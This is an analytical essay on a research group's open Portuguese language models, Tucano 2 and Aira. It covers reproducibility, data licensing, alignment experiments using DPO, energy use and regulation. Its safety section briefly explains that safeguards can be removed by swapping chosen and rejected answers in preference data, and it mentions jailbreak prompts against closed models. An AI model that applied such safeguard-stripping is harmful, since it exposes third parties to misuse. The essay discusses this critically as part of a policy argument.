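An outsider can repeat the group's work on the nine Tucano 2 models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3 by downloading Qwen3, swapping the tokenizer with the same public tool, and training on the same Portuguese text with the same settings. But the group's training accounts for less than 0.13 per cent of the computing behind the largest of these models. Nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the rest, or check whether Qwen3's training data included the Brazilian exam questions that the group later tested it on. The group searched its own synthetic text for overlaps with benchmarks and removed them, but it could not do this for Alibaba's 36 trillion training tokens.

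The paper nevertheless calls Tucano 2 "fully open". It says Qwen3 was chosen for its good scores, permissive licence and convenient range of sizes, but none of these reasons answers the objection. The group's earlier survey was also lenient. It gave GPorTuguese-2 full marks, although that model adapts OpenAI's GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI never released. In effect, the group has judged developers only on what they added to existing models. That is a reasonable way to compare teams, but it doesn't meet the group's own definition of open-source, under which others can retrain the model. The Open Source Initiative's clearer definition requires data information and code for whatever produced the parameters, so the adapted Tucanos would appear to fail it. Only the native Tucano 2 model avoids this problem.

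The classifier that filtered the first version of GigaVerbo learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings of text quality. It matched them almost perfectly on 11,000 test samples, but this doesn't show that human readers would agree with the ratings. The classifier labelled about 50 million of the 145 million documents as low quality, and the group removed those for which it was more than 95 per cent confident. Outsiders can't examine how GPT-4o arrived at its ratings, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model at any time.

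In response, the group published the classifier's label and confidence for every document, so others can rebuild the same training mixture or choose a different cut-off. For GigaVerbo-v2, the group replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B and printed the grading instructions in the paper, so outsiders can now rerun the grading too.

The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 produced about 70 per cent of the synthetic Portuguese that Qwen2.5 models wrote for Tucano 2. Anyone can download the text, or run the same models on the same source material, although a new run would produce different wording. But nobody can trace a mistake or a slant in the text back to the data Alibaba used to train the models. This affects the native model too, since synthetic Portuguese made up 39 per cent of its last training stage.

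Most of the text in the group's collections comes from web pages, largely through Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web. The group has published the collections, so outsiders can train on the same text, but it's less clear whether everyone may legally do so. The licence appendix to the Tucano 2 paper lists a dozen or so sets of terms. Some allow almost any use, while others require credit, require derived works to carry the same licence, or forbid commercial use. The paper describes the whole release as permissively licensed, but the appendix doesn't explain how the non-commercial terms fit with that. A company that wanted to train on GigaVerbo-v2 would have to work out which parts it could use. The licence on a collection also doesn't settle the rights of the people who wrote the pages in it.

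European law may make full openness riskier than secrecy. According to an article on All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, the EU's exceptions for text and data mining allow AI training on copyrighted material but not its redistribution. Corrêa's group works in Germany and redistributes its training text. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes the resulting incentive for secrecy. Publishers of text collections such as Dolma, which the Allen Institute built for OLMo, face legal questions about their contents. Closed developers may well have trained on the same material, but that is much harder to prove. If a complaint forced Corrêa's group to take GigaVerbo down, the group's code and descriptions would still satisfy much of the initiative's definition, but nobody without a copy of the data could reproduce Tucano exactly.

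### Reuse so far

Little reuse by others is documented. Polyglot lists a version of the larger Tucano chat model that someone converted to run on OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models efficiently on its own hardware. It also lists three demonstrations of how to run the models or build a simple chat page for them. The OpenVINO conversion needed only the parameters and a permissive licence, so an open-weight release would have been enough for it.

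The group's use of other people's releases is better evidence that open release saves work. Only about six billion of the 320 billion tokens in GigaVerbo-v2 came from web crawls that the group processed itself. It took most of the rest from collections that others had already cleaned and published, to avoid wasting resources on repeating that work. It built the quality filter for the first GigaVerbo on BERTimbau, an open Brazilian model from 2020. The group has also reused its own releases. Tucano uses TeenyTinyLlama's tokenizer, and an early Tucano checkpoint later served as a fair baseline for models trained on similar amounts of the new text.

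The people who download the models may care less about full openness than the group does. On Polyglot's Hugging Face page, the smallest base model adapted from Qwen3 had 427 downloads, while the native one, which outsiders can fully retrain, had 80. These numbers are small, and automated downloads can inflate them.

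## How open release fits his work on ethics, alignment and governance

Corrêa called for open data in AI ethics before his group had published a Portuguese model. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão et al., 2023) came out in October 2023, three months before TeenyTinyLlama, and reviewed 200 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. Three earlier reviews, of 84, 36 and 21 documents, had not released their data in a form that let others repeat the work. Corrêa and his co-authors published their data and code, along with a dashboard for exploring them. In his thesis, Corrêa argues that transparency matters even more when findings bear on ethics or public policy.

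### Missing voices in AI ethics

The review team started from two public lists, a list of 167 documents kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch and a list of 90 called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more, keeping only documents they could read in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. Each member read a share of the documents and recorded who wrote them, where, and which principles they contained. One person then checked all 200 and merged similar principles into 17 groups.

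The United States produced 58 of the documents, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20. Western Europe and North America account for 132, or two thirds of the sample. The review gives their share as "a third", which doesn't match its counts. Latin America produced seven, three of them Brazilian. India and Africa produced one each.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection laws, and that much of the debate there takes place in academic papers and other formats that the review excluded, so they don't conclude that Africans and Indians have little to say about AI. The team's five languages are also all European, so the review could include a guideline in Hindi or Bengali only if someone had translated it.

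The review is weak evidence of worldwide support for open models. It puts open source in the same group, one of 17, as cooperation and fair competition. About 46 per cent of the British documents mention something in that group, but a document that only recommends that companies cooperate counts as much as one that recommends they publish their code.

The TeenyTinyLlama paper presents native models as a way into AI ethics and alignment research for people who don't speak English. Reading the group's models as a remedy for the missing voices goes beyond what the two papers say. The review found a shortage of published guidelines, and a ministry in Dhaka or Maputo can write guidelines without a language model.

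The case is stronger for technical research. In his thesis, Kluge Corrêa describes trying to measure how well his Portuguese chatbots had been aligned. He found no Portuguese version of the toxicity test he had used in English. On a public Portuguese leaderboard, his chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. If alignment methods don't carry over between languages, he asks, "what exactly are we measuring?" Researchers need models and tests in the languages concerned to find out.

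### Alignment research

The thesis, *Dynamic Normativity*, sets out four "necessary" and three "sufficient" conditions for aligning AI systems that learn from data. The necessary conditions are philosophical: intelligent behaviour involves goals, human behaviour reflects intentions, those intentions reflect people's preferences about what ought to happen, and people's actions leave traces of those preferences in their surroundings. If these hold, a system that models people and their surroundings well can learn their values indirectly. The sufficient conditions are practical. Developers should combine people's conflicting preferences coherently, make those preferences part of what the system learns from, and add safeguards against harmful side effects.

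Kluge Corrêa uses the labels "necessary" and "sufficient" loosely. In the thesis abstract, he claims that any learning-based process that can't meet both sets of conditions will fail, which would make the sufficient conditions necessary too. Elsewhere he treats alignment as a matter of degree that depends on how well developers meet the conditions. He presented the thesis to a reading group in April 2025. *Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment* (2025), the group's notes, recommends treating the conditions as philosophical conditions and practical guidelines. It also says that present-day chatbots already follow the guidelines to some extent, but that alignment still isn't solved.

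Corrêa tried out the second practical condition on Aira, his series of small chatbots. He built them from models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters that anyone could download, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. He published three versions of the instruction data, with about 41,000, 81,000 and 50,000 examples. Chatbots such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 generated the answers. The group later trained TeenyTinyLlama's chat model on a dataset with the same size and format as the second version.

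He also released a preference dataset of 35,000 requests, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. He used it to train the smallest English Aira with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model by minimising this quantity:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)) − β log(π(r|x)/π₀(r|x)))]

Here x is the request, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it π₀. The constant β sets how strongly differences between the two models count, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the dataset. Training makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting model.

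The results were modest. On ToxiGen, a test built from toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, the original GPT-2 scored 43.62. Instruction training raised this to 48.62 and DPO to 54.79. He could afford only one DPO run, so this is more a demonstration than a finding. Instruction training also made all the models with more than a billion parameters worse at school science questions. The one built on TinyLlama fell from 30.89 to 25.26, about what guessing would give.

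Hardly any of Aira's preference data came from Brazilians. Corrêa had no budget for human raters, so he used a scoring model from the Open Assistant project to rank the answers he generated himself. Much of the Portuguese came from machine translation. He is frank about the problem and imagines a critic asking, "Ain't we aligning AI with AI?"

His first practical condition has the same gap. He devotes a chapter to combining conflicting human rankings and favours the Borda count, in which an option scores the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, weighted by how many people hold each ranking. Unlike some majority-based methods that other alignment researchers use, it guarantees that adding people who prefer A to B can't change the winner from A to B. But he had no human rankings of his own to use with it. Because the data are public, a Brazilian team could replace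 Aira's preferences with rankings by Brazilians, which is an advantage over a closed chatbot, though someone would still have to collect those rankings.

The group complains that nobody can explain a good score without seeing the training data, and Corrêa's thesis applies the same point to alignment. He argues that when a closed model does better on an alignment test, outsiders can't tell whether it behaves better or has memorised leaked test questions. The argument is a good one, but it supports giving researchers access to the data, which a developer could do without letting everyone download the model.

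### Environmental cost

Only 22 per cent of the 200 guidelines mention sustainability and 19.5 per cent mention labour rights. In the thesis, Kluge Corrêa criticises the "tunnel vision" of counting only carbon dioxide when AI hardware also depends on copper, gold, lithium and coltan, some of it mined by exploited workers, including children.

Corrêa and colleagues began by tracking the electricity used to train TeenyTinyLlama and estimating the resulting emissions, both with a program called CodeCarbon. Training the two base models took 128.5 kilowatt-hours and produced the equivalent of 47 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which they compare to a 185-kilometre car journey.

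They also recorded how well the larger model predicted text as its energy use rose. The second half of the energy produced only about a fifth of the recorded improvement. The group still trained its later models for much longer, because a small model needs a lot of text to perform well. The first Tucano project used about 130 times as much electricity as TeenyTinyLlama's two training runs.

Tucano 2 used about 20,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted the equivalent of some 7,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 0.38 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. That is close to the rate for TeenyTinyLlama, which the group also trained in Germany. Most of the electricity went into producing synthetic text, so a count limited to training would have missed it.

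In the Tucano 2 paper, Corrêa and colleagues also estimate material use, which partly answers the complaint in the thesis. They attribute 0.307 kilograms of copper to their ten training runs. Counting the Qwen3 base models adds 105.63 kilograms, about 340 times as much. Chips outlast any one project, so these estimates depend on how long a chip is assumed to last and how hard it works, and the gap between them is more informative than either one alone. The environmental impact of the adapted Tucanos looks small mainly because most of the total came from Alibaba's earlier work on the base models.

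None of these figures covers what happens after release. Nobody can meter the electricity used by a model that people run on their own machines, as a company can when it runs its own chatbot. Kilograms of copper also don't measure the conditions in which miners dug it up.

The group's claim that open release saves energy by sparing others the same work is plausible but unmeasured. Testing it would require knowing how many teams used the data or models instead of making their own. The documented reuse is small. Free models may also lead people to use AI more, which would cancel part of the saving.

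### Safety and misuse

The group's first safeguard is to filter the training text. For TeenyTinyLlama, Corrêa and colleagues adapted BERTimbau, the open Brazilian model, to score the toxicity of Portuguese text. They then dropped web documents that scored above a set threshold. For Tucano 2, they trained new toxicity graders.

Corrêa's Aira experiments offer some support for this approach. Meta had filtered OPT's training text heavily, and the smallest OPT scored 55.21 on ToxiGen before any alignment training, better than the similarly sized GPT-2 scored after both rounds of that training. The two models differ in other ways, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap. Filtering also has a practical advantage for open models, because a user can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing requests but has to supply new text to teach it anything that was filtered out.

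The second safeguard is a warning in the TeenyTinyLlama paper that the models make things up, repeat historical biases and can produce toxic language. The paper urges anyone planning a real application to do their own risk analysis, have people moderate the output, and make sure audiences know they are dealing with a language model. The advice is sensible, but the group can't enforce it. It also gives the hardest job to users who may know much less about the model than the people who trained it.

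Kluge Corrêa doesn't claim that alignment training makes a model safe. In his thesis, he calls it naive to think that 50,000 polite conversations could erase the unwanted behaviour a model has absorbed from terabytes of text. He thinks the training mostly restricts the model's output, and that people who get around the restrictions show that the unwanted behaviour remains.

The main objection to open release is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw or patch one that it runs on its own servers. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. Corrêa explains that if they swap the chosen and rejected answers in a preference dataset, the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests will teach it to comply. He gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3 that someone had trained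 to comply with any request.

Closed models can be misused too. Corrêa notes in the thesis that people keep finding prompts that get past the safeguards of models whose parameters they can't see. So closing off open models would remove only one route to misuse.

Corrêa's own models are too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. TeenyTinyLlama was trained on so much translated text that it tended to translate programming commands into Portuguese, writing "importar" instead of "import". Tucano 2 is far better, but a hacker would have no reason to choose it because it still codes much worse than Qwen3-4B, which anyone can already download.

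Fraud and abuse in Portuguese, Hindi or Bengali are a more realistic worry, because the group is trying to make models more fluent in those languages. But the largest commercial chatbots also write Portuguese, and the group's public toxicity models could help moderators. For models of this size, the benefits to researchers and users very probably outweigh the risk.

That conclusion depends on the models being weak, so we can infer little from it about much stronger ones. In his chapter on teaching values to AI, Corrêa does not settle the dispute over removing safeguards. He writes that some people regard as entertainment what others regard as harm, and that perhaps the most anyone can hope for is "personal alignment", with each user's AI following that user's values. This might be enough for a rude chatbot, but it doesn't protect third parties from a user whose model can break into a hospital's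 computers.

Other parts of the thesis count against releasing such a model. Corrêa takes the possibility of human-level AI seriously and says that good security research prepares for the worst case. He also recommends containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach or do, as a complement to alignment. He notes that some of the best models are available only through services that monitor and restrict them, and full release removes that protection. He doesn't conclude in the thesis that this is a reason against release, but it follows from his premises once a model can do serious damage.

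### Regulation

Corrêa wants binding rules for AI, but he worries about who will write them. In the 2023 review, he and his colleagues found that only 4.5 per cent of the guidelines proposed legally binding regulation. Even among government documents, the share was 18.7 per cent. They concluded that the world needed "clear and enforceable rules".

In the thesis, Kluge Corrêa calls regulation a double-edged sword. Self-regulation lets large technology companies act with impunity, but badly designed law could entrench them. Unlike universities and open-source developers, they can afford lawyers, fines and compliance staff, and they have the influence to shape the rules in their favour. He compares this to the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to increase competition. It required new companies to negotiate connections with the established ones, and in his account the cost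 of doing so helped the incumbents stay dominant.

His sharpest warning is that rules limiting what models can do would put the future of AI in the hands of the largest companies, because only they would be able to do advanced work. He makes this connection between openness and governance himself. This part of his position also conflicts most directly with the misuse objection, since a rule based on capabilities is the obvious way to restrict a model that could do serious harm without restricting Tucano.

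The cost of compliance is a good reason to regulate small developers lightly. It is a much weaker reason to exempt all open models, because some of the most capable ones come from large companies such as Alibaba and Meta, which can afford lawyers and safety tests. A law could exempt a university team training a three-billion-parameter model for Bengali and still require a large company to test a powerful model before publishing it. That would address most of Corrêa's concern about concentrated power, although university researchers who wanted to build an equally powerful model would face the same tests with far less money.
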